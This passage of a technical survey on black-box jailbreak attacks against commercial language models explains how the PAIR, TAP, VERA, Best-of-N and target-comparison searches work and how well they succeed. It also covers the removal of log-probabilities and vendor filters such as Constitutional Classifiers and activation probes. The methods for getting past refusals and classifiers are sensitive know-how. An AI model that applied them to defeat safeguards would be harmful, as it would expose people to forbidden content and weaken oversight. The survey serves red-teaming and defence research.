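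Both changes removed a convenient way to read the loss, but an attacker could still reconstruct it from other features. The last method hardly needs reported probabilities. Even if the interface returns only text, an attacker who can set a token's bias and see which token is chosen can compare any token with the most likely one. To stop attackers from recovering the loss, a vendor has to consider which features reveal probabilities in combination, as well as individually.

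### Which models returned log-probabilities in 2026

OpenAI has since removed log-probabilities from most uses of its leading models. According to its changelog entry of 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, its flagship at the time, does not support them. In *Using GPT-6*, the guide for the whole family, OpenAI tells developers to delete every log-probability setting from their requests unless they have switched off reasoning, the text that a model generates for itself before it answers. Some of the models don't allow developers to switch off reasoning.

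| Model | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No, because reasoning is always on |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Apparently available with reasoning off |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | Returned in developers' tests, with faults |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | No |

The last two rows are based on *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a forum thread in which developers compared their results. GPT-5.1 listed up to five candidates per token. The three later models gave the probability of the chosen token, but mostly returned an error when a developer asked for alternatives. An attacker learns little from that probability alone, because he can see that a refusal's opening "I" has become less likely, but not whether "Sure" or another way of refusing has become more likely.

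Anthropic's interface for Claude returns only text. The changelog entry for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released on 17 November 2026, does not mention log-probabilities. OpenAI will shut down the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, which will remove much of what remains of the access to log-probabilities that attackers used in 2024.

OpenAI's documents give no reason for the removal, and security need not be the main one. Log-probabilities mean less for a model that reasons first. The probability of an answer a to an input x is then

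p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(a | x, r),

a sum over every possible piece of reasoning r. An interface that reported log-probabilities for the answer would give p(a | x, r) for the one piece of reasoning that the model happened to produce. On the next attempt the number could be quite different, so a search that relied on it would have to average over many attempts.

The smaller GPT-6 models remain a possible weak point. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, some prompts that worked on GPT-5-mini also worked on GPT-5. If attacks transfer in the same way within the GPT-6 family, and a vendor reports probabilities for a small model, an attacker could use them to search for prompts that also work on the large one. Reasoning might prevent this, since the attacker would be searching on a model that answers immediately but attacking one that reasons first.

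### The loss from fine-tuning services

Some vendors let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on their own examples. The customer uploads pairs of inputs and desired replies, and the vendor adjusts a private copy of the model and reports on the training. These reports usually include the training loss, which measures how unlikely the model finds the desired replies. An attacker minimises this same quantity, and here it comes from the closed model itself. Labunets and colleagues used the reported loss in 2025 to guide attacks on Google's Gemini models.

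Fine-tuning is a clumsier source of feedback than log-probabilities. A training job takes much longer than an ordinary request, and the reported loss may be an average over several examples or change as training proceeds. But a vendor can't just hide the loss, because honest customers need it to see whether training is working.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to a notice from the company, organisations that had never used fine-tuning lost access to it on 7 May 2026, those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July, and the remaining customers will lose it on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, but running them doesn't reveal a training loss. An attacker with a new account has therefore been unable to obtain training losses from OpenAI since May 2026. The notice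 doesn't mention attacks. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer guessed that the company wanted to save money.

### Reply openings and repeated sampling

Some interfaces let a customer write the first words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Programmers use this to fix the format, for example by starting a table for the model to fill in. An attacker can use it to write the agreeing opening that a suffix search tries to produce, though the feature reveals no new information. P(A) in the formula above is then 1, and the attack's success depends on whether the model refuses partway through its reply. A vendor can remove the feature or train the model to refuse even after it appears to have agreed. Such training also works against suffixes that produce the agreeing opening.

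Repeated sampling means sending the same input many times and counting how often each reply appears, to estimate the probabilities that the vendor withholds. It works without any special feature, as long as the model chooses tokens with some randomness. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs*, found that repeated sampling combined with user-written openings can replace missing log-probabilities, though this requires many queries.

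How large the cost is depends on how rare the wanted event is. To have a 95% chance of seeing an event of probability p at least once, one needs about 3/p samples:

| Probability of the wanted opening | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 |

Sampling is therefore nearly useless at the start of a search against a model that refuses firmly, but it becomes practical once the model sometimes complies.

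Vendors can do little about repeated sampling except charge for it and limit it. GPT-6 Astra no longer lets customers adjust how random its replies are, but its ordinary replies still vary. Returning the same reply to identical text would not prevent sampling, because an attacker could get a new sample by changing a comma.

### The cost to honest users and researchers

Developers use log-probabilities mainly to find out how confident a model is. Suppose a bakery has a model sort customers' messages into orders, complaints and questions. The software can act on a "complaint" label if the model gives it a probability of 99%, but a person should read the message if the probability is 55%. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who used log-probabilities this way for classification reported that they disappeared when he also asked for replies in a fixed format. Another asked in *Logprobs deprecated for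 gpt-5 models?* whether OpenAI would bring them back, or whether anyone knew another way to score confidence.

Developers can estimate a label's probability by sampling repeatedly, but this is expensive. If the true probability is 80%, asking 100 times gives an estimate with a standard error of 4 percentage points, at 100 times the price of asking once. Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence in words, but the stated figure isn't guaranteed to match the probability.

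But the bakery needs to distinguish 55% from 99%, while an attacker at the start of a search needs to distinguish one in a million from one in a hundred thousand. A vendor could serve the bakery and hinder the attacker by rounding probabilities to the nearest per cent and omitting any below 1%. This wouldn't stop a search that begins with a good handwritten prompt, since the agreeing word may already have a probability of several per cent. The restriction would also have to cover the bias setting, or attackers would use it to raise small probabilities above the cutoff. Even so, it would hide the part of the loss that is hardest for attackers to estimate by sampling, and honest users would lose very little.

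Removing log-probabilities also hinders outside safety researchers, who need the same small probabilities as attackers. Without them, a tester can't tell whether a model was one token away from complying or far from it, since the refusal reads the same in both cases. Vendors could restore access for selected researchers through dedicated programmes. For everyone else, the removal lowers the measured success rate of attacks such as GCQ to zero without changing the model. The gain in security is also smaller than this drop, because some attacks that use only the text of replies outperform those that use log-probabilities.

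## Attacks guided by replies alone

An attacker who sees only the target's text replies can't measure the loss, but can still search for an input that works. The attacker can have a second language model read each reply and write a better request, send thousands of random variants until one works, or ask the target which of two inputs comes closer to success.

### PAIR

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which automates what a persistent person does in a chat window. It uses an attacker model, which writes requests, and a scoring model, which judges the replies. The input is a description of the forbidden output, and the result is a readable request that obtains it:

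1. The attacker model reads the goal and instructions for one style of persuasion: role play, logical argument or an appeal to authority. It writes a request.
2. The target answers, without seeing any earlier attempts.
3. The scoring model reads the request and the reply, and decides whether the reply contains the wanted content.
4. If it doesn't, the attacker model receives the request, the reply and the score, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and tries again.

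A written refusal can help the attacker. If the target declines to give the lemon-cake recipe but offers to talk about baking in general, the attacker model can build its next request on that offer.

For each request, Chao and colleagues ran PAIR in 30 separate conversations of up to three attempts each, for a maximum of 90 queries. Out of 100 forbidden requests, PAIR succeeded on 51 with GPT-3.5, 48 with GPT-4 and 73 with Gemini Pro, but on only 3 with Claude Instant 1.2 and none with Claude 2.1. Successful attacks on the first three models took an average of 33.0, 23.7 and 23.5 queries, respectively.

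These averages leave out the failures, which use all 90 queries. On GPT-4, 48 successes averaging 23.7 queries and 52 failures at 90 add up to about 5,800 queries, or 121 per jailbreak. That is still far fewer than the 256,000 losses that GCG computes in one run. PAIR also needs no special hardware. Against the open-weight model Vicuna, it took 34 seconds and cost less than three cents per jailbreak.

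### TAP

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned the chain of attempts into a tree, in a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). The attacker model writes four revisions of each request. Before the target sees them, the scoring model discards those that have drifted off the forbidden topic. The target answers the rest, the scoring model rates each reply from 1 to 10, and the ten highest-rated requests go into the next round. The search stops at the first reply rated 10, or after ten rounds.

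The table shows the results of Mehrotra and colleagues on 50 requests. The query counts are averages over all requests, including failures.

| Target | PAIR: success | PAIR: queries | TAP: success | TAP: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 37.7 | 76% | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 11.3 | 96% | 12.4 |
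| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |

GPT-4 both guided the search and judged whether it succeeded. This biases the results in the attack's favour, because any reply that GPT-4 wrongly rates 10 ends the search and counts as a success. The researchers also judged the replies by hand and got similar results.

TAP's lead over PAIR is much smaller on HarmBench, a standard collection of forbidden requests with its own classifier for judging replies. *VERA* (Lochab, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 400 of these requests. TAP succeeded 39.2% of the time on GPT-3.5, compared with 35.0% for PAIR, and 38.8% on Gemini Pro, compared with 35.1%. Sending the plain requests to GPT-3.5 worked 33.0% of the time, so PAIR added only two percentage points.

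All these targets date from 2024 or earlier. In the later tests by Lian and colleagues, TAP never succeeded on GPT-5.

### What the feedback contributes

Much of the success of PAIR and TAP seems to come from having a model write many different requests, even though both look like searches that learn from each refusal. Chao and colleagues found that PAIR's jailbreaks most often came at the first attempt in a conversation, before the attacker model had seen any reply, or at the second. Returns diminished as conversations got longer, and beyond 50 attempts the attacker model tended to get stuck repeating itself, so they used 30 short conversations instead of a few long ones.

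The score matters even less in PAIR. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR with the same attacker model and several scoring models. The share of requests for which at least one of 25 attempts worked stayed nearly constant. A better scoring model only helped pick out the best attempt, so an attacker who can send all 25 gains little from one. The attacker model still read the target's replies, so the experiment doesn't show that feedback is useless.

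TAP depends more on the score because it determines which requests TAP keeps. When Mehrotra and colleagues removed the check for off-topic requests, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Without the check, off-topic requests can take up the ten places and displace better ones.

Removing the branching lowered the success rate to 48%, even though the researchers ran this version 40 times on each request. They conclude that branching is crucial, but the comparison may be unfair. The version without branching used an average of 33.1 queries per request. Even if the failed requests accounted for all the queries, each would have used only about 64 over 40 runs, or fewer than two per run. Most runs must have ended almost immediately, presumably because a single off-topic revision left nothing to continue from. PAIR avoids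 this problem because it continues after a bad revision.

### The capability gap

In the original PAIR tests on Vicuna, GPT-3.5 was a worse attacker (69%) than the much smaller Mixtral (88%) and Vicuna itself (78%), although a better writer might be expected to write more effective requests. Chao and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5's own safety training got in the way, and that the model was also harder to keep to the required format.

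Panfilov and colleagues removed this complication by training the refusals out of 22 open-weight models before using them as attackers. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, some with commercial targets, using PAIR, TAP and two other methods that imitate human persuasion. Each attack had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

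An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its exam score. Success correlated more strongly with scores on questions about psychology, philosophy and other social sciences than with scores on science and mathematics questions, perhaps because jailbreaking by conversation is a kind of persuasion. More capable targets were harder to break, particularly once their capability exceeded the attacker's.

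For an attacker with score a and a target with score t, the paper defines the capability gap as

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = log[p / (1 − p)].

Its median curve then predicts the success rate from

logit(success rate) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

The strongest attacker had a score of about 0.62. The formula gives it a success rate of 68% against a target with a score of 0.40, 31% against one with the same score, and 5% against one with a score of 0.85. So a company's unchanged model can become easier to attack because someone releases a better open-weight model.

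The exam score is a rough stand-in for the ability to resist attacks. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training. More capable models also tend to be newer, and their developers have had more time to work on safety, so the curve may reflect that extra time as much as capability. The study used closed reasoning models only as targets, so it doesn't show how good they are as attackers.

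Panfilov and colleagues also use the curve to forecast that human testers will become less effective as models improve. They treat a human as an attacker with an exam score of 0.898. The forecast seems shaky because people, unlike the four automated attacks, invent new methods and apply a trick that worked on one request to others.

### Attackers trained for the task

PAIR and TAP leave the attacker model's weights unchanged and vary only the text it reads. VERA, by Lochab and colleagues, trains the attacker model by reinforcement learning, adjusting its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This training uses the gradients of the attacker model, whose weights the person running the attack has, while the target still returns only text.

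For each forbidden request, a copy of Vicuna-7B writes a batch of prompts x. The target replies to each, and a scoring model gives each reply a rating J between 0 and 1. Each prompt then receives the value

f(x) = log J + log P(x) − log q(x).

Here P(x) is the probability of the prompt under the original Vicuna, and q(x) its probability under the version in training. The first term rewards success, the second keeps the prompts fluent, and the third discourages the model from writing the same prompt over and over. The weights then move in the direction

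(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) ∇ log q(xᵢ),

where n is the number of prompts in the batch. Training stops at the first success, because the attacker model deteriorated when it continued for too long.

On the HarmBench requests, VERA succeeded 53.3% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 48.5% on Gemini Pro, roughly 10 to 14 percentage points more than TAP. On Llama-2-7B-Chat it reached only 10.8%, compared with 32.5% for GCG with full access. The attacker model learns from differences between scores, so it has little to learn from if a model refuses everything in the same way and all the ratings are close to zero.

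Prompts that VERA found on Llama-2-7B-Chat also worked on GPT-3.5 53.5% of the time. This is weak evidence of strong transfer, because there were only about 43 such prompts, all for requests on which VERA had broken even a very resistant model. GPT-3.5 would probably have been easy to break on many of those requests anyway. Prompts built on Gemini Pro never worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Training an attacker model is mainly useful for someone who wants many different jailbreaks for one request, since the trained model can write new ones with little extra work. In a test on Vicuna-7B with a fixed time limit, VERA produced at least 2.5 times as many successful prompts as two methods that modify handwritten templates. It also sent more queries to the target, which matters more on a commercial service than on one's own computer. Each new request requires new training. Citing earlier work, Panfilov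 and colleagues report that attackers trained against one target model often do poorly against newer targets.

### Best-of-N

The attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) makes random changes to the spelling of a request while keeping it readable to a person. It swaps letters within words, switches between capitals and small letters, and replaces a few characters. The attacker sends up to N variants, and a scoring model checks each reply until one contains the forbidden content. No variant depends on the reply to another, so the attacker can send them all at once.

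The researchers used 159 HarmBench requests and checked the apparent successes by hand. When each request was sent once, unaltered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro with none. With 10,000 variants of each request, the success rate was 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 89% on GPT-4o. With 100 variants, it was 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o. For Gemini, the researchers had switched off an optional safety filter, as any customer could.

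Resending the same text many times can also produce a jailbreak, but with 500 attempts on three commercial models, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as unaltered ones. The attack still worked when Hughes and colleagues minimized the randomness of the models' replies, though its success rate on text fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points. Most of the useful variation therefore comes from the input.

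The researchers found no pattern in the changes that worked. Variants often succeeded by luck. When the researchers resent successful ones, they worked 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, requests that needed many variants on one model usually needed many on others too.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a Best-of-N figure is meaningful only if the N attempts differ. If the input and the target's reply never change, 10,000 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct replies per request divided by N, which was between 0.97 and 1.00 in its main experiments.

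### The power law

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate followed a simple curve quite closely:

−log(success rate) = a · N⁻ᵇ.

The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 variants and 78% at 10,000, correspond to a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28. If the same curve continued, the success rate would be 88% at 100,000 variants and would not reach 95% until about three million. The curve approaches 100%, but the last few requests would take an extremely large number of variants.

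A tester can use the curve to save queries. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 text variants and predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

The curve probably reflects the mix of requests more than it reflects language models. For a single request with a fixed chance of success per variant, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. But a test set mixes easy requests with hard ones that take many more attempts. Averaging over a wide range of difficulties can produce a curve close to a power law, a result that *Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes as well established.

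The same paper disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that the rate starts to rise faster when N is very large, as if a different law took over. *Escaping Alignment* finds this consistent with the limited size of the test sets. Every test set has a hardest request, and once N is large enough to break it, no harder requests remain to slow the curve. A tester can therefore reasonably forecast the success rate for ten times as many attempts on the same requests, but not for a thousand times as many or for other requests.

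### Asking the target to compare two inputs

Zhang and colleagues use the target model itself to get a substitute for the loss. The simplest method, asking the model to rate from 1 to 100 how likely it is to comply with a given prompt, works poorly because models often refuse to answer or keep returning the same few numbers. In a test with pictures on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the model's stated confidence was nearly always 0, 5 or 95, while its actual probabilities changed gradually.

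Even an accurate percentage would be too coarse at the start of a search, when the chance of compliance may be far below one per cent both before and after a helpful change. A comparison avoids this problem because the attacker only needs to know which of two prompts is better. Any general tendency of the model to overestimate or underestimate itself also affects both prompts.

For jailbreaks, the search works much like the random searches described earlier, with the comparison in place of the loss:

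1. Add a suffix to the request and make a second version in which random tokens replace a stretch of the suffix.
2. Show the target both versions and ask which is more likely to lead it to begin its reply in a certain way. For GPT and Claude models, the opening is that of a typical refusal, and the attacker wants the version less likely to produce it.
3. Keep the better version and repeat. Test promising versions by sending them as ordinary requests.

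The search can work even if some of the model's answers are wrong. In the test on Qwen, the model sometimes preferred the worse of two pictures, but only when they differed little, so these mistakes set the search back only slightly. More often, it failed to recognise an improvement, which only slowed the search. The researchers did not run this check on jailbreak prompts.

### Results within 200 queries

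The table shows the success rates Zhang and colleagues reported on 50 forbidden requests, with at most 200 queries per request. The search that uses log-probabilities comes from Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion. Both searches started from the same handwritten prompts, which Andriushchenko and colleagues had adapted to each model.

| Target | Before the search | Log-probabilities | Comparisons | Mean queries (comparisons) |
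|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | Not available | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | Not available | 40% | 79.3 |

The text of the paper claims at least 98% for all models, which is wrong for Claude Sonnet 4.

The result for GPT-4.1 mini is surprising, since log-probabilities contain more information than a choice between two options. Zhang and colleagues think pushing the model towards an agreeing first word may trigger its defences, while a comparison looks harmless. The two searches also had different goals, since the one with log-probabilities was meant to make "Sure" more likely and the one with comparisons was meant to make a refusal less likely. A reply can open with neither "Sure" nor a refusal,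 so the second goal may be easier to reach. If so, log-probabilities of the refusal might have worked just as well.

It is also unclear how much the comparisons contributed. On GPT-4.1 mini, the attack needed fewer than five queries on average, so it could try only a few changes to the suffix. Perhaps a good handwritten prompt with a few random suffixes would have worked nearly as often. The paper's tables don't include a search that kept random changes without asking the target. The longer searches on the Claude models, which both started from 0%, are better evidence that the method works.

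On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, starting the search from a random suffix instead of the handwritten prompt lowered the success rate from 100% to 78% and raised the average number of queries from 12.5 to 27.9. On Llama-3.1-70B, the starting point made almost no difference.

Comparisons did about as well as log-probabilities in a second test, on prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a document, hoping that an AI assistant will follow it while working on the document for its user. Over 56 test cases, optimised suffixes raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 23.2% to 75.0% with comparisons and to 76.8% with log-probabilities. On Claude Sonnet 3.7, which doesn't offer log-probabilities, comparisons raised it from 26.8% to 62.5%.

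The method fails when a model refuses to compare prompts. GPT-4o mini consistently refused to choose between two jailbreak prompts, although it did compare prompt injections. Zhang and colleagues suggest training models to refuse all comparisons that could guide an attack, but this would also affect people with honest reasons to ask which of two prompts a model is more likely to answer.

### Whether more capable models are more exposed

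Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to their attack. Their best evidence comes from tests with pictures, where the comparison-only attack's success rate rose with model size within the Qwen family, from 5.3% on the 3B model to 21.0% on the 7B model and 47.4% on the 72B model. The 3B model always chose the first picture, regardless of their order, so its choices could not guide the search.

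But small models were not harder to fool. When the attacker could read the models' probabilities, the success rates were 93.0%, 96.5% and 82.5%, so the largest model was the most resistant. The 3B model resisted the comparison attack only because it couldn't answer the comparison question. More capable models give an attacker better guidance, which may or may not offset their greater resistance.

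The results on text are also mixed on whether more capable models are easier to attack. The larger Llama model took about half as many queries as the smaller one, though attacks on both succeeded for every request. Claude Sonnet 4 is newer and more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but attacks on it succeeded for only 40% of requests, compared with all of them for the older model. The handwritten prompts may have been less suited to Claude Sonnet 4, or it may have had better safety training.

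Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable targets were harder to break, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but the attacks get their guidance from different models. In PAIR, the guidance comes from an attacker model that stays the same while the target improves, whereas in comparison attacks it comes from the target and improves along with it. A new model could therefore resist PAIR better than the old one but be more helpful to an attacker who asks it to compare prompts. Whether the new model is safer overall would then depend on how often it refuses to compare.

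### Queries, cost and readability

| | Rewriting (PAIR, TAP) | Random variation (Best-of-N) | Comparison by the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries per request | Up to 90 for PAIR; 12 to 116 on average for TAP on commercial models | From 100 to 10,000 | 5 to 79 on average, at most 200 |
| Other models needed | One to write and one to score | One to score | None during the search |
| Finished input | Ordinary prose | The request with garbled spelling | Usually a handwritten prompt with a gibberish suffix |
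| Use of the scoring model | After every reply | To notice a success | To confirm a success |

Best-of-N needs by far the most queries, but each is short and cheap. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 attacking GPT-4o with 100 variants per request. That probably covered all 159 requests, in which case 10,000 variants of one request that the model keeps refusing would cost roughly $6 to $11. For most attackers, money is therefore less of an obstacle than the risk that the vendor may notice thousands of near-identical queries.

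The more queries an attacker sends, the more they depend on a scoring model. A person can check five or even fifty replies for what the attacker asked for, but reading 10,000 is impractical. At that scale, even a scoring model with a low false alarm rate will mark many failed attempts as successes. Hughes and colleagues had to correct for these errors by hand, and a false alarm could also end the search on a request too early.

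Readable attacks are harder to filter out than gibberish. Chao and colleagues tested a filter that blocks text a language model finds very improbable. On Vicuna, it lowered PAIR's success rate only from 88% to 81%, but GCG's from 56% to 3%. The filter would presumably also block most gibberish suffixes from a comparison search. Readable prompts sometimes work on other models too. Of 42 jailbreaks that TAP found on GPT-4 Turbo, 34 also worked on GPT-4o, but only 6 worked on Claude 3 Opus. By contrast, many Best-of-N variants fail when the attacker sends them to the same model a second time.

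Attackers can also combine these methods with other techniques. Hughes and colleagues preceded the request with a long series of invented conversations in which an assistant complied with similar requests. Alone, these conversations worked on 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Combined with random variation, they reached a 74% success rate after 274 variants, while random variation alone needed about 6,000.

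An open-weight surrogate can also reduce the number of queries needed. Chen, Meng and colleagues (*Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, 2026) argue that sending hundreds of queries is unrealistic on commercial services. They found that a refusal usually depends on a few words in the request, and that different open-weight models largely refuse the same requests. Their attack, TriageFuzz, uses a surrogate's internals to find the words that contribute most to a refusal, then rewrites only those parts. They report success rates of 84% on GPT-4o and 94% on GPT-3.5 within 25 queries per request, and changing the surrogate altered the results by no more than 3 percentage points.

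## Filters, account bans and the cost of many queries

An attacker without access to weights or gradients must learn from the model's replies. The vendor's filters limit what the attacker learns from each query, and account bans limit how many queries the attacker can send.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes protecting GPT-6 Astra with a combination of trained refusals, classifiers around the model and later searches of past traffic for abuse. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk get a version that refuses a wider range of requests. The table lists the main layers a vendor can use.

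| Layer | What the attacker sees | What it costs the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the request | A fixed message | A query, and perhaps a mark against the account |
| Classifier on the reply, or a probe inside the model | The reply up to the point where the filter stopped it | The same |
| Rerouting to a weaker model | An ordinary reply, perhaps of lower quality | Time spent checking whether the reply is any good |
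| Rate limit | Nothing new | Time |
| Warning or ban | That the vendor has noticed | A new account |

Rerouting a query to a weaker model can mislead an attacker more than refusing it, because the attacker may mistake the weaker model's reply for a success. Treating suspicious accounts more strictly causes a similar problem, since the attacker's queries can change the system he is attacking. For the same reason, honest testers may measure a stricter product than the one ordinary customers use.

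### How Anthropic trains its filters

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company trains them:

1. Write a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is on the permitted list, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is on the forbidden one.
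2. Have a language model that hasn't learned to refuse write requests of every kind, with harmless and harmful replies.
3. Multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Have a model invent further attacks, and add harmless requests from contractors.
4. Train one language model on the examples to judge requests, and another to judge replies.

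The permitted list matters because a filter trained only on examples of forbidden chemistry might learn to block all chemistry. When a new danger comes up, Anthropic can change the list and generate new examples.

Users expect to see a reply while the model is still writing it, so the second classifier can't wait for the end. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will turn out to be harmful. For a reply t₁, …, t_T with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), training minimises

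λ · L_text + Σₖ BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ)).

BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. L_text is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which keeps the classifier from drifting too far from a normal language model. λ sets the weight of L_text. When the classifier is in use, the reply stops as soon as the estimate passes a threshold.

Anthropic tested an improved version of its classifiers on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals, about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, was not statistically significant.

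### Tests with human attackers

Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a guarded prototype model to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying and nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. One report looked like a success until Anthropic found that a fault in the surrounding software had displayed up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply.

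The public test ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counts 339 participants who passed at least one question, with more than 300,000 conversations and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline.

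The test produced only one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, but all four complete passes came at the end, which suggests that a longer test would have produced more. However, the conditions favoured the attackers in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether a reply contained enough detail, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a real service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and retrained the classifiers.

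### The two-stage successor

Further testing showed that the first system had trouble with requests scattered across harmless text, and with replies in a code that made sense only alongside the request. These disguises make the model less useful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that two such disguises lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science exam from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap worried the researchers because a better disguise might reduce the model's performance less.

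Their first remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads each reply together with the request. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they put a linear probe in front of it, which computes

z = w · h + b

at every token, where h is a list of the numbers inside the guarded model, and w and b are learned weights. The model has to compute h anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives the same reason for using probes as misuse monitors, and OpenAI has used classifiers on internal activations since GPT-5.6.

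In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier. The system then decides using a weighted sum of the two scores, 55% probe and 45% classifier. The two tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than alone. The probe also puts an outside attacker at a disadvantage, because it reads the internals of a model the attacker cannot run.

The table compares the versions that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A jailbreak counted as "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

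| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Production requests refused | Added computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

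The savings are large and clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and some were tested with different questions and rewards.

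Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure comes from the 2025 paper. Cunningham and colleagues give 0.073% for their own version of the old design, and measured from there the drop is about a third. Two of the other designs refused fewer requests than the final one.

Participants tested the final system for 1,736 hours and found no universal jailbreak. They found none for the third system in the table either, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a bounty programme finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends a good deal on who takes part.

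### Why one bit is a poor guide

A filter that returns a fixed message gives the attacker one bit per query, blocked or not blocked. Suppose the filter blocks anything with a risk score above 0.5, and a plain request for the lemon-cake recipe scores 0.99. A change of wording that lowers the score to 0.90 gets the same message as one that raises it to 0.995. If every nearby attempt is blocked, the attacker can't tell which changes lower the score.

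In fact, the attacker usually gets much less than one bit, because he can predict the answer. If a share q of attempts gets through, the average information per query is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

For q = 1/100,000, each query yields about 0.00018 bits, so it takes about 5,500 queries to learn one bit.

Most of the methods described so far fail under these conditions. A filter gives PAIR no written refusal to work from, and an attacker can't ask it which of two prompts is more likely to get through. The Boundary Attack needs a starting input that already succeeds, which an attacker facing a filter doesn't yet have. Trying random variations also works much less well than it does on an unfiltered model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that random search failed completely even on basic classifiers.

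### The automated attack of February 2026

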